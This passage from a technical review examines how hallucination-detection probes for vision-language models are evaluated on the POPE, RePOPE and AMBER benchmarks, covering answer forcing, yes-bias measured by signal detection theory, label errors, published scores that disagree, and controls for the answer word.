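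Research on text models, by contrast, favors reading the written answer over first-token scores. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that these scores badly misrepresent the answers instruction-tuned models write to multiple-choice questions, especially where refusals are likely. *Look at the Text* (2024) found the written answers more robust when the two disagree. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because a model that opens with "My answer is" has not yet answered at its first token, whereas LLaVA-1.5-7B answered all 9,000 POPE questions with its first token. Checking whether a model answers with its first token also matters for probing, because forcing a "Yes" there poorly imitates a model that would have begun with "The image shows".

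Spaces also affect scores on multiple-choice tests. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 text models and varied only whether the space before the answer letter was a separate token or part of the letter's token. Accuracy changed by up to 11%, and Qwen 2.5 72B replaced Llama 3.1 70B as the top model on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

### Yes-bias and signal detection

The two-token readout made LLaVA-1.5-7B appear to have a yes-bias, a tendency to say yes whatever the image shows. Many early VLMs did have this bias. *HallusionBench* (2023), a test built around visual illusions and misleading questions, introduced two measures of it. The Yes Percentage Difference is the share of questions the model answers with yes minus the share for which yes is correct, so an unbiased model scores 0. The False Positive Ratio is the share of wrong answers that are yes. On the adversarial counts above, the correct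 readout gives a difference of −0.05 and a ratio of 0.36, while the two-token readout gives +0.26 and 0.93.

Neither measure shows how well the model tells present objects from absent ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, measures that separately. It supposes that each question gives the observer some amount of evidence for a yes, and that the observer says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The sensitivity *d′* is the distance between the average evidence on yes-questions and on no-questions, in units of their spread. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. Both follow from the hit rate *H*, the share of present objects that get a yes, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of absent objects that get a yes:

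$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

where *z* is the inverse of the normal distribution function. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains in applying these formulas to language models' decisions, a positive *c* means caution about saying yes. A negative *c* is a yes-bias. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, used the same pair of numbers for VLMs that had to say whether two photographs showed the same animal, since a model that says yes to every balanced pair would otherwise get a respectable-looking 50%. (When a rate is exactly 0 or 1, *z* is infinite, so they first adjust the counts slightly.)

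On the adversarial split, the correct readout has 1,174 hits and 182 false alarms, each out of 1,500. The rates are 0.783 and 0.121, with *z* values of 0.781 and −1.168, so *d′* is 1.95 and *c* is +0.19. The two-token readout has rates of 0.959 and 0.561 and *z* values of 1.735 and 0.154, which makes *d′* 1.58 and *c* −0.94. The same calculation for all three splits gives:

| Split | Readout | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d′* | *c* |
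|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Correct spellings | 0.794 | 0.029 | 2.72 | +0.54 |
| Random | Two unused tokens | 0.961 | 0.327 | 2.21 | −0.66 |
| Popular | Correct spellings | 0.794 | 0.075 | 2.26 | +0.31 |
| Popular | Two unused tokens | 0.961 | 0.453 | 1.88 | −0.82 |
| Adversarial | Correct spellings | 0.783 | 0.121 | 1.95 | +0.19 |
| Adversarial | Two unused tokens | 0.959 | 0.561 | 1.58 | −0.94 |

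Most of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors on POPE are "no" answers about objects that the annotators marked as present. These account for 326 of its 508 errors on the adversarial split and 309 of 352 on the random split. The paired-forcing rule labels them as hallucinated, though object hallucination ordinarily means the opposite, reporting an object that is absent.

The drop in *d′* from 1.95 to 1.58 would mean that the two-token readout both added a bias and lost information about the image if the evidence varied equally on yes-questions and no-questions, as the formula assumes. The audit's data suggest that it doesn't. Jayakumar and Thilak report the mean and standard deviation of the gap between the best "yes" logit and the best "no" logit for each kind of right and wrong answer. Combining these gives a gap with a mean of about +1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on yes-questions, compared with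 −1.2 and 1.0 on no-questions.

When the spreads are unequal, *d′* changes even if only the threshold moves. If the gaps are roughly bell-shaped, lowering the threshold from 0 to about −1.4 would raise the false-alarm rate to 0.561 and the hit rate to about 0.96, almost exactly the two-token readout's rates. The two-token readout therefore seems to have done worse mostly because its threshold shifted.

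Changing the prompt can also shift the criterion while barely changing F1. Jayakumar and Thilak ran LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B on 500 adversarial questions with two prompt templates, its own and LLaVA-1.5's. F1 was 86.2 with the first and 87.2 with the second. But the yes-rate rose from 41.4% to 54.6%, so at least 66 answers changed, and *c* went from +0.48 to −0.22. An experimenter collecting the model's errors would get mostly denials with the first template and mostly false alarms with the second.

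A small logit gap can also warn of errors, without any probe. On the adversarial split, the gap averaged 1.76 for correct answers and 0.87 for wrong ones, a difference of 1.06 standard deviations. If both distributions were normal with equal spread, the gap would detect the model's own errors with an AUROC of about 0.77. This is close to the 0.79 that the conversion formula for forced scores gave for the same model, using other published figures.

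However, knowing that an answer is doubtful does not reveal the right one. Jayakumar and Thilak tried nine ways of correcting the answer logits, most of which lowered the "yes" scores when some signal suggested weak visual evidence. All nine scored below the baseline of 82.21, and the best reached 81.71. Precision rose and recall fell, as also happened when they lowered every "yes" score by a fixed amount. Attention to the image did not help either, since it was slightly higher for wrong answers than for correct ones.

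A probe can be more accurate than the model's answers because it learns its own constant *b*, which sets its threshold. If a model has good evidence about the image but answers yes too readily, a probe trained on its hidden states, or even on its logit gap, would be more accurate just by setting a higher threshold for yes. To show that the hidden states hold information missing from the answer, one has to compare sensitivities, or the AUROCs of the logits and the probe.

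*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with answers in six text models, both as base models and after training as assistants. When the models judged whether negated statements were true, probes recovered the truth almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect it. When the models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a text, their answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round. A bias toward yes or no cannot cause this reversal, because it shifts the threshold equally for all texts and leaves their order unchanged.

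### How far POPE still separates models

In *To See or To Please*, a study of how VLMs respond to blank images, Hong and Quan (2026) also tested nine open models on 600 POPE questions each. Seven scored above 85%, and the best six were within about three points of each other on F1. LLaVA-NeXT-7B, one of the older models, scored 88.0%, higher than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which is ten times its size and scored 86.8%. With 600 questions, sampling error alone is around 2.7 points either way on each accuracy, so much of the order near the top may be chance.

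The models differ more in criterion, or how readily they say yes, than in accuracy. On the adversarial questions, 100 with a present object and 100 with an absent one, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had 75 hits and 2 false alarms, for an accuracy of 86.5%. Qwen3-VL-8B had 85 hits and 15 false alarms, for an accuracy of 85.0%. Misses account for 25 of the first model's 27 errors and half of the second model's 30. Pixtral-12B, the weakest of the nine models, said yes to 69.5% of these questions.

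Annotators made some of the remaining errors. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) re-examined all 500 POPE images, with two people agreeing on a label of yes, no or ambiguous for every question. Of the questions originally labelled "Yes", 9.3% were labelled wrongly and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labelled "No". The wrong "Yes" labels mostly involve look-alikes, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle or a mouse and keyboard labelled as a laptop. The wrong "No" labels come from small or hidden objects, such as a person in the background. The ambiguous cases include teddy bears, which were labelled as bears in one image but not in another.

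Neuhaus and Hein corrected the wrong labels, dropped the ambiguous questions and scored 17 models again. Some of the changes in average F1 were large:

| Model | Yes-rate on POPE | POPE F1 (rank) | RePOPE F1 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1 (1) | 91.3 (10) |
| Ovis2-4B | 46.0% | 89.9 (3) | 94.2 (1) |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7 (4) | 91.1 (12) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7 (12) | 94.1 (2) |
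| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4 (14) | 92.9 (4) |

Models that readily say yes did worse relative to others once POPE's labels were corrected. For example, a model that calls a scooter a motorcycle was marked correct under the old label, but its answer now counts as a false alarm, meaning a yes when the object is absent. The old labels had thus rewarded a slight bias toward yes. On the random split, false alarms nearly doubled for most models after the correction. The new labels do not make the test much harder, though, and many models still get more than 90% right both on questions where the answer is yes and on questions where it is no.

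### What wrong labels do to a probe

A wrong annotation affects paired forcing symmetrically. It reverses the labels of both recordings in the pair, so a true "No" counts as hallucinated and a false "Yes" as faithful. Leaving the ambiguous questions aside, Neuhaus and Hein's percentages imply that a share *e* of about 6% of POPE's labels are wrong. If the wrong labels are unrelated to the probe's scores, then

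$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1 - 2e)\left(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

and a perfect detector of false answers would score only 1 − *e*, about 0.94.

The attention probe of Wang, Jin and colleagues scored about 0.97 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the label errors are presumably not random with respect to the probe's scores. The probe may give borderline scores to exactly the mislabelled questions, which would lower its overall result only slightly. Or it may have learned to match the annotators' labels, treating "Yes" as faithful when the picture shows a scooter. Both possibilities give similar results on POPE's labels, and testing the same probe on the corrected labels would help distinguish them.

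In theory, mislabelled training data is less of a problem. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) showed that AUROC can be optimised without knowing how often the labels are wrong, and *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) builds on the result that the best detector is the same for clean and corrupted labels. But these results assume that the mistakes are random within each class. A probe can learn mistakes that cluster on particular objects, such as scooters and teddy bears.

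Wrong labels do much more damage when probes are tested on a model's own answers, because real errors are rare there. Suppose a model gets 5% of 10,000 questions wrong, and 6% of the labels are wrong, independently of whether the model's answer is right. Then 1,040 answers are labeled as errors, but only 470 of them are real errors and the other 570 are correct. Even a perfect error detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.72.

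*SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single view of the image, examines the image further for others, and gives each answer a reliability score. Under POPE's original labels, 234 of its single-view answers counted as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of those were right, 41 were ambiguous and 56 were still wrong. The AUROC of the reliability score rose from 80.5 to 89.6 with one of the two models tested and from 80.4 to 89.0 with the other, although neither the answers nor the scores had changed.

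Corrected labels complicate paired forcing. RePOPE drops many more yes-questions than no-questions, so "No" is now the correct answer to about 57% of the remaining questions. A detector that uses only the forced word would therefore score 0.57 unless the experimenter first balances the two kinds of question.

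## Experiments that probe forced answers

Li, Geng and colleagues, Zhang, Wu and colleagues and Wang, Jin and colleagues each forced both answers to the POPE questions and trained a classifier on the model's internal activity. They recorded different parts of that activity, and their classifiers range from about three thousand adjustable weights to more than a hundred million. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the set-ups were:

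| | Recording | Numbers per answer | Classifier | Division of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Geng and colleagues | Hidden state in the last layer | 4,096 | Neural network with three hidden layers | Two-thirds or three-quarters for training |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | Outputs of all 1,024 attention heads | 131,072 | Neural network with an information bottleneck | Different images for training and testing |
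| Wang, Jin and colleagues | Attention shares in all 1,024 heads | 3,072 | Linear | 80% of images for training, 20% for testing |

The results on POPE are nearly the same. Averaged over the three splits, the first method has an AUPRC of 96.0, and the other two have AUROCs of 96.5 and 97.0.

### Token probability and the hidden state

Li, Geng and colleagues wanted to detect hallucinations without a second model or an outside source of facts. On yes-or-no questions, they compared a probe on the hidden state with two other measures, the forced token's negative log probability and the entropy. Entropy necessarily stayed at chance because both candidate answers share one distribution, so the useful comparison was between token probability and the probe.

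They used the last layer because of a plot. When they reduced LLaVA-1.6-7B's hidden states to three dimensions, the true and false answers almost overlapped at the fifth layer and separated clearly at the last. The probe is a network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, which they trained for 20 passes through the data without tuning its settings. The AUPRC scores were:

| Split | Detector | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B |
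|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Token probability | 86.6 | 95.9 | 96.2 | 97.0 |
| Random | Probe | 94.4 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Popular | Token probability | 82.1 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| Popular | Probe | 91.0 | 97.9 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| Adversarial | Token probability | 77.4 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| Adversarial | Probe | 87.2 | 92.4 | 93.3 | 93.5 |

The probe outperforms token probability in every comparison, by 4.5 points on average. Its lead is largest for MiniGPT-4, the weakest of the four models, and only 1.5 points for the two LLaVA-1.6 models on the adversarial split. Token probability achieves most of the probe's score without any training.

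The way the data was divided may have helped the probe a little. Li, Geng and colleagues give the training share as about two-thirds in one place and three-quarters in another. Their chance level, 48.73% for every POPE split, fits three-quarters better. That share would leave 1,500 of the 6,000 recordings for testing, and 731 false answers out of 1,500 is 48.73%. A two-thirds share would leave about 2,000, and no whole number out of 2,000 gives that percentage.

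The split between training and test sets seems to have separated some pairs, so they probably assigned recordings one at a time. If they did this at random, about three-quarters of the test recordings had their partner (the same image and question with the other answer) in the training set. A flexible network could then learn from the forced "Yes" that this kitchen has no refrigerator, and apply that to the forced "No". This seems to have raised the score only slightly. Wang, Jin and colleagues kept the training and test images separate and used only a linear probe on the same hidden state, but still got an AUPRC of 95.4 with LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with 96.0 for the flexible network.

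The probe did much worse on GQA, a dataset of questions about objects, attributes and relations in real photographs. Li, Geng and colleagues used 9,050 yes-or-no questions about 397 images. The probe scored between 69.1 and 84.6, while token probability scored between 66.9 and 80.3. Chance was 48.5. Blurring the images also weakened both detectors considerably.

The probe could not detect one kind of error. The sentences "There is a red apple and a cute kitten" and "There is a red orange and a cute kitten" produced almost the same hidden state at the final position, because the wrong word came several words earlier. A one-word answer avoids this problem because the false word is the last word.

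### An information bottleneck on the head outputs

Zhang, Wu and colleagues suspected that certain attention heads carry a signal of hallucination, mixed with much irrelevant information about grammar and wording. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, each of the 1,024 heads outputs 128 numbers at the answer token, for a total of 131,072. A classifier trained on all of these numbers with only a few thousand examples can easily fit chance patterns in the training data, so VIB-Probe first compresses the numbers into a much smaller summary.

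Call the recording *v*, the summary *z* and the label *y*. The information bottleneck principle is to choose the summary that minimises

$$\beta\, I(v;z) - I(z;y)$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The first term penalises everything the summary retains about the recording. The second rewards whatever the summary reveals about the label. The constant β sets the price of retaining information.

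Nobody can compute these terms directly without knowing the full probability distribution of the recordings, so VIB-Probe uses an approximation that a network can optimise, called the variational information bottleneck. An encoder network converts the recording into a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of 256 numbers, and training draws *z* at random from the resulting normal distributions. A linear layer turns *z* into a probability of hallucination, *p̂*. The loss for one recording is

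$$\underbrace{-y\log\hat p-(1-y)\log(1-\hat p)}_{\text{prediction}}\;+\;\beta\,\underbrace{\tfrac12\sum_{j=1}^{256}\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-\log\sigma_j^2-1\right)}_{\text{compression}}$$

The prediction term is the cross-entropy, which is large when the probe is confident and wrong. The compression term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distributions are from a standard normal. It is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. Then *z* is random noise with the same distribution for every recording, so it carries no information. To convey any information, the encoder has to move a mean away from 0 or reduce the noise, and either change increases the divergence.

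For example, a number with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a divergence of 2.3. Zhang, Wu and colleagues increase β gradually to 0.0003, so this number adds 0.0007 to the loss. If all 256 numbers were like it, they would add 0.18, compared with a prediction loss of 0.69 for a fifty-fifty guess. The penalty is small for any single number but large when information is spread over all of them. At test time the probe uses the means and leaves out the noise.

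VIB-Probe's AUROC on POPE ranged from 94.2 to 97.0 across MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaging 95.9. On a sample of 5,000 AMBER questions, it averaged 84.5. The next-best method was DHCP, the detector based on attention patterns, which averaged 95.1 on POPE and 83.7 on AMBER.

Removing the compression term lowered VIB-Probe's AUPRC on POPE with Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 96.4 to 92.1. That is below the 95.9 of a simple probe on the last hidden state, so this large network needs the compression term. A smaller classifier can work without it. Wang, Jin and colleagues trained a linear probe on the same head outputs, with only a standard penalty on large weights, and re-ran VIB-Probe on the same data. Over six models, the linear probe averaged 94.8 on POPE and 97.2 on AMBER, while VIB-Probe averaged 95.1 and 96.3. VIB-Probe therefore had no clear advantage on yes-or-no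 questions, although it has about 135 million weights when used with LLaVA-1.5-7B, nearly all of them in its first layer.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues also tested their probes, without retraining, on images they had rotated, blurred, brightened or darkened. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, VIB-Probe clearly held up better, falling from 96.5 to 88.8 while the hidden-state probe fell from 94.7 to 76.9. The drops are hard to interpret by themselves because blurring can hide the object from the model as well as disturb the probe.

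A further experiment used the probe to change the model's output. When the risk score is high, the method finds the 5% of heads that most affect it, scales some of their outputs down slightly and generates the token again. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE rose from 82.6% to 83.7%. The method calculates the risk before the model chooses its next token, so for a one-word answer it does this before the model has produced "Yes" or "No". Paired forcing cannot train a probe for that position, because the two recordings in a pair are identical there. The small gain is therefore weak evidence that the detected signal helps cause wrong answers.

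### Attention shares, head by head

Wang, Jin and colleagues discarded the content of the head outputs and kept only the four attention shares of each head. For head *h* in layer *l*, each share is the sum of the answer token's attention weights over one group of tokens:

$$\pi_{l,h,s} = \sum_{i \in s} A_{l,h}[i], \qquad s \in \{\text{sys}, \text{img}, \text{txt}, \text{slf}\}$$

The groups are the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's output. In a one-word answer, the output group can contain only the answer token.

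The four shares add up to one, so three numbers are enough to describe them. The detector uses three logarithms of ratios, which are the same as differences between logarithms:

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\left[\tfrac13\left(\log\pi_{\text{img}}+\log\pi_{\text{txt}}+\log\pi_{\text{sys}}\right)-\log\pi_{\text{slf}}\right] \\ u_2 &= \sqrt{\tfrac23}\left[\log\pi_{\text{img}}-\tfrac12\left(\log\pi_{\text{txt}}+\log\pi_{\text{sys}}\right)\right] \\ u_3 &= \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\left[\log\pi_{\text{sys}}-\log\pi_{\text{txt}}\right] \end{aligned}$$

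The first compares the input with the model's own output, the second compares the image with the two kinds of text, and the third compares the system prompt with the user's text. For each head, Wang, Jin and colleagues calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these numbers over the true answers in the training set. They call this average behaviour the head's faithful role. They then express every answer as a deviation from it,

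$$r_{l,h} = \frac{u_{l,h} - \mu_{l,h}}{\sigma_{l,h}}$$

and call a systematic departure on false answers a "Role-Break". A logistic regression on the deviations of all heads gives the probability that the answer is false.

They repeated every experiment with three random divisions of the images and averaged the results. These are the AUROC scores:

| Model | POPE random | POPE popular | POPE adversarial | AMBER |
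|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 87.0 | 94.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 97.6 | 98.1 | 92.1 | 96.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98.2 | 98.5 | 94.3 | 98.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 98.2 | 98.6 | 94.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.9 | 98.8 | 95.9 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.7 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 98.6 |

The average over both benchmarks and all six models is 96.95. On POPE alone, the average is 96.5, compared with 94.0 for a linear probe on the last hidden state and 88.1 for token probability. Qwen3.5-9B does well with recordings of just 384 numbers, which are small because only 8 of its 32 layers use ordinary attention.

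The adversarial split lowers the average by more than four points. As Neuhaus and Hein point out, the three splits share their images and their questions about present objects, so the drop must come from the questions about absent objects, such as a refrigerator in a kitchen that has an oven and a sink but no refrigerator.

More surprisingly, with the LLaVA models, both this probe and that of Li, Geng and colleagues score about the same on the popular split as on the random one. LLaVA-1.5-7B itself gives more than twice as many false alarms on the popular split, and its token probability also gets worse at identifying false answers. The probes may have learned to correct for the model's tendency to expect common objects. A less interesting possibility is that a probe trained on the popular split could pick up regularities from the question alone. Absent objects in that split come from a short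 list of common ones, so if a question asks about a toothbrush, there is almost certainly one in the picture. Training on the random split and testing on the popular one would help to separate the two explanations.

The overlap between splits also weakens a claim about transfer. Li, Geng and colleagues found that a probe trained on the popular split did about as well on the other datasets as probes trained on each of them. But the other POPE splits use the same images as the popular split, and half of their questions also appear in it.

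#### What the detector needs

To find out which steps matter, Wang, Jin and colleagues started with the average shares in each layer and added one step at a time. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, the AUROCs on POPE were:

| Representation | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares averaged over the heads in each layer | 95.0 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| Separate shares for every head | 97.1 | 95.8 | 93.2 |
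| After subtracting the mean on true answers | 97.1 | 95.8 | 93.2 |
| After dividing by the standard deviation | 97.1 | 95.8 | 93.2 |
| After converting to log ratios (full detector) | 97.0 | 95.9 | 93.1 |
| Full detector, averaged over heads again | 94.8 | 89.9 | 78.5 |

Keeping the heads separate accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Averaging them loses information because some heads attend to the image more than usual on a false answer, while others attend to it less. For the LLaVA and Qwen models, though, even the layer averages score about 94 to 96.

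Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation could hardly have helped, as a line of algebra shows:

$$w\cdot\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+b=\frac{w}{\sigma}\cdot x+\left(b-\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

Any linear probe on the deviations is also a linear probe on the original shares, with different weights and a different constant. Wang, Jin and colleagues accept that these steps mainly make the result easier to interpret. The experiment therefore supports the claim that attention differs between true and false answers in a way specific to each head, but it doesn't show that comparing a head with its own "role" improves detection.

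The total size of the deviations separates true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.89 for Qwen3-VL-8B. This looks like direct support for the idea of a break, but it could happen even if the model never combined the forced word with the content of the image. Suppose a share differs from its average by *au* + *tv*, where *a* is the forced word and *t* the correct answer, each +1 or −1 as before. The deviation is then ±(*u* + *v*) for true answers, where *a* = *t*, and ±(*u* − *v*) for false ones. Dividing by the standard deviation on true answers makes the typical size 1 for true answers and |*u* − *v*|/|*u* + *v*| for false ones. If *u* is 1, this ratio is 3 when *v* is −0.5 and one-third when *v* is +0.5. Over many heads, the large ratios outweigh the small ones, so false answers appear to deviate more.

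The linear result is better evidence, because a linear probe on the raw shares scores 97.1 even though it cannot multiply *a* by *t*. After Wang, Jin and colleagues matched true and false answers on total size, that measure alone scored at chance, but the full pattern still scored 0.92 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.94 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Attention to the question was at least as informative as attention to the image. Averaged over the six models, the share of attention on the user's text alone scored 96.1 on POPE, and the share on the image alone scored 95.4. The shares on the system prompt and on the answer token itself each scored about 88.

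The two papers' results differ on where in the network the signal appears. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, VIB-Probe had an AUPRC of 73.8 on POPE when it used only the first 16 layers, and 93.2 with the last 16. The attention shares in the first half of the layers had an AUROC of 95.6, averaged over six models. The difference could be due to recording head outputs in one case and attention shares in the other, since where a head attends may reveal a mismatch before the head outputs contain it in usable form. *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), which also compares head activity on supplied true and false answers, found the most sensitive heads mostly in layer 30.

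Wang, Jin and colleagues say they can't tell whether the attention changes cause hallucinations, result from them or reflect an attempt at correction. For one-word answers, the changes can't have caused the hallucination, because the recorded attention is computed with the answer already in the input. It could still influence whatever the model writes next.

Their probe needs few training examples. Trained on only 50 true and 50 false answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reached an AUROC of 93.6, compared with 95.6 for 500 of each and 96.9 for the full training set. They also ran controls for the effect of the answer word, which matter more than these differences in AUROC for determining what the probe measures.

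### Published scores that disagree

Zhang, Wu and colleagues and Wang, Jin and colleagues tested several of the same detectors on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Besides those already described, both included MetaToken, a small classifier that uses statistics about the token and attention. Their AUROCs should be similar, but many are not:

| Detector | POPE, Zhang, Wu and colleagues | POPE, Wang, Jin and colleagues | AMBER, Zhang, Wu and colleagues | AMBER, Wang, Jin and colleagues |
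|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 64.3 | 93.3 | 64.7 | 90.5 |
| Entropy | 77.4 | 80.1 | 62.1 | 65.2 |
| Hidden-state probe | 94.7 | 95.2 | 77.5 | 97.1 |
| MetaToken | 93.1 | 93.6 | 74.6 | 96.4 |
| DHCP | 94.9 | 93.8 | 82.1 | 93.9 |
| VIB-Probe | 96.5 | 94.9 | 83.0 | 96.4 |

The two papers' scores for the trained detectors are within two points of each other on POPE but differ by 12 to 22 points on AMBER. The ranking on AMBER also differs, with the hidden-state probe more than five points behind VIB-Probe in the first paper and slightly ahead of it in the second.

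#### AMBER

Both groups describe forcing both answers, and both use separate images for training and testing. Wang, Jin and colleagues read the "Yes" or "No" token, while Zhang, Wu and colleagues read "the last answer token", which would be a different token if their answers ended with a full stop or another marker. But that difference would also apply to POPE, where the two groups' scores agree.

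The amount of data differs more. Wang, Jin and colleagues used all 14,216 AMBER questions, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues used 5,000. This difference seems too small to matter so much, since 50 examples of each kind were enough to reach 93.6 on POPE, although AMBER's questions are more varied.

The choice of questions could matter more. Zhang, Wu and colleagues describe the 5,000 questions as a random sample in one place and as "a curated subset" in another. A detector that recognised AMBER's existence questions could classify every answer to them from the forced word alone, because the correct answer is always "No". If it guessed on the remaining questions, and their correct answers were split evenly between "Yes" and "No", its AUROC on the full set would still be about 0.79. Two of the trained detectors in the first paper score below that on AMBER. Perhaps the 5,000 questions included few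 existence questions, so this shortcut was not available.

Even this would leave much of the gap unexplained. If one false and one true answer are drawn at random from all of AMBER, the chance that neither belongs to an existence question is about 43%. If the first paper's scores applied to those pairs and the probes ranked every other pair correctly, the hidden-state probe's score would rise from 77.5 to 90.4 and VIB-Probe's from 83.0 to 92.7, still below the 97.1 and 96.4 that the second paper reports. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also say that their scores are averages over subsets. If those subsets are AMBER's question types, the gap is even harder to explain, because the forced word alone would get a perfect score on the existence subset.

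#### Token probability

On POPE, token probability scores 64.3 in one paper and 93.3 in the other. This measure uses no classifier or training set, so the two groups must have computed it from different tokens or inputs.

The lower score can't be the probability of the answer word alone. If nearly all of the probability is on "Yes" and "No", the conversion formula for forced scores implies that the answer word's probability has an AUROC of at least the square of the model's accuracy. Zhang, Wu and colleagues report 82.6% accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, so its minimum AUROC is 0.68. For LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B the minimum is 0.71, but they report 0.63.

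Their formula averages the negative log probability over all the tokens in the answer, so an extra token could be responsible. When Li, Geng and colleagues added a full stop, the average AUPRC for LLaVA-1.5-7B over the three splits fell from 91.8 to 56.0. Zhang, Wu and colleagues report 63.9, which is closer to the result with the full stop. But for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, the full stop reduced the AUPRC only to 82.8, while Zhang, Wu and colleagues report 66.4. Forcing a spelling that the model does not normally use might also distort the probabilities. Jayakumar and Thilak found unused tokens of this kind in an evaluation script. Neither explanation has direct support.

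#### Entropy

Li, Geng and colleagues found that entropy performed at chance on POPE, but both later papers report scores near 80 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. A score that high is possible only if the pairs are incomplete or the entropy was computed after the forced word. Wang, Jin and colleagues seem to have used complete pairs. They report a full training set of about 2,400 true and 2,400 false answers per split, which matches an even division of 80% of the 6,000 recordings in each split.

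So the reported entropy probably comes from the position after the forced word. In most software, the logits stored at a token's position are predictions for the next token, so it would be easy to use them by accident. The paper's formula describes the distribution at the scored token's position, but this doesn't establish which logits were used. Scores near 50 don't fit the complete-pairs rule either. Under that rule, MiniGPT-4's entropy should score exactly 50 on AMBER, but it scores 45.0.

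Li, Geng and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. Their test with the full stop included the entropy at the position after the answer word, and the AUPRC for LLaVA-1.5-7B stayed between 50.3 and 51.1 whether they used the average or the larger of the two entropies. Including the uninformative entropy from the first position might have hidden a signal in the second, but the scores near 80 remain unexplained.

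These discrepancies affect how much a probe seems to add to the model's own confidence. With LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, VIB-Probe beats token probability by 32 points in the paper that introduced it. The best probe leads by 3.7 points in Wang, Jin and colleagues' results, and by 4.2 points on AUPRC in Li, Geng and colleagues' results. The two smaller figures come from token probabilities that agree with each other and with the model's accuracy, so a gain of about four points is the better estimate for this model.

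## Control experiments: answer word, object presence or hallucination

On POPE, a linear probe on attention shares separates true from false forced answers with an AUROC of about 0.97. However, the forced word also differs between the two groups, every false "Yes" comes from a question about an absent object, and some objects are absent more often than others. A probe could score well using any of these differences without detecting anything specific to hallucination.

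### The answer word

Wang, Jin and colleagues ran two controls for the forced word, both on POPE. In one, they trained a logistic regression on a single fact about each recording, whether the answer was "Yes" or "No". In the other, they separated the "Yes" recordings from the "No" recordings and trained and tested a new attention probe within each group, where the word is always the same. The AUROCs were:

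| Model | Word alone | Forced "Yes" only | Forced "No" only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.500 | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.962 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.500 | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.968 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.500 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 0.974 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.500 | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.970 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.500 | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.933 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.500 | 0.924 | 0.936 | 0.906 |

The word-only result had to be 0.500. Each image has as many questions about present objects as about absent ones, so paired forcing gives equal numbers of false "Yes" and false "No" recordings. Splitting the data by image keeps the test set balanced too. The result confirms that the data are balanced, but it is not evidence about the attention probe.

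The scores within each polarity are evidence that the probes don't depend on the forced word. A probe that did would fail when the word never varied, but probes trained on one word do at least as well as those trained on both.

#### AMBER is not balanced

A detector that always treats "Yes" as the more suspicious word has an AUROC equal to *s*, the share of questions whose correct answer is "No". To see why, draw one hallucinated and one faithful recording at random. "Yes" makes up a share *s* of the hallucinated recordings and 1 − *s* of the faithful ones. The hallucinated one wins if it is a "Yes" and the faithful one is a "No", which has probability *s*². The two tie if they have the same word, which has probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), and AUROC counts half of the ties:

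$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{word}} = s^2 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2s(1-s) = s$$

This is the highest value a probe can reach from the answer word alone when *s* is at least one half. When *s* is smaller, a trained probe gives "No" the higher score and reaches 1 − *s*.

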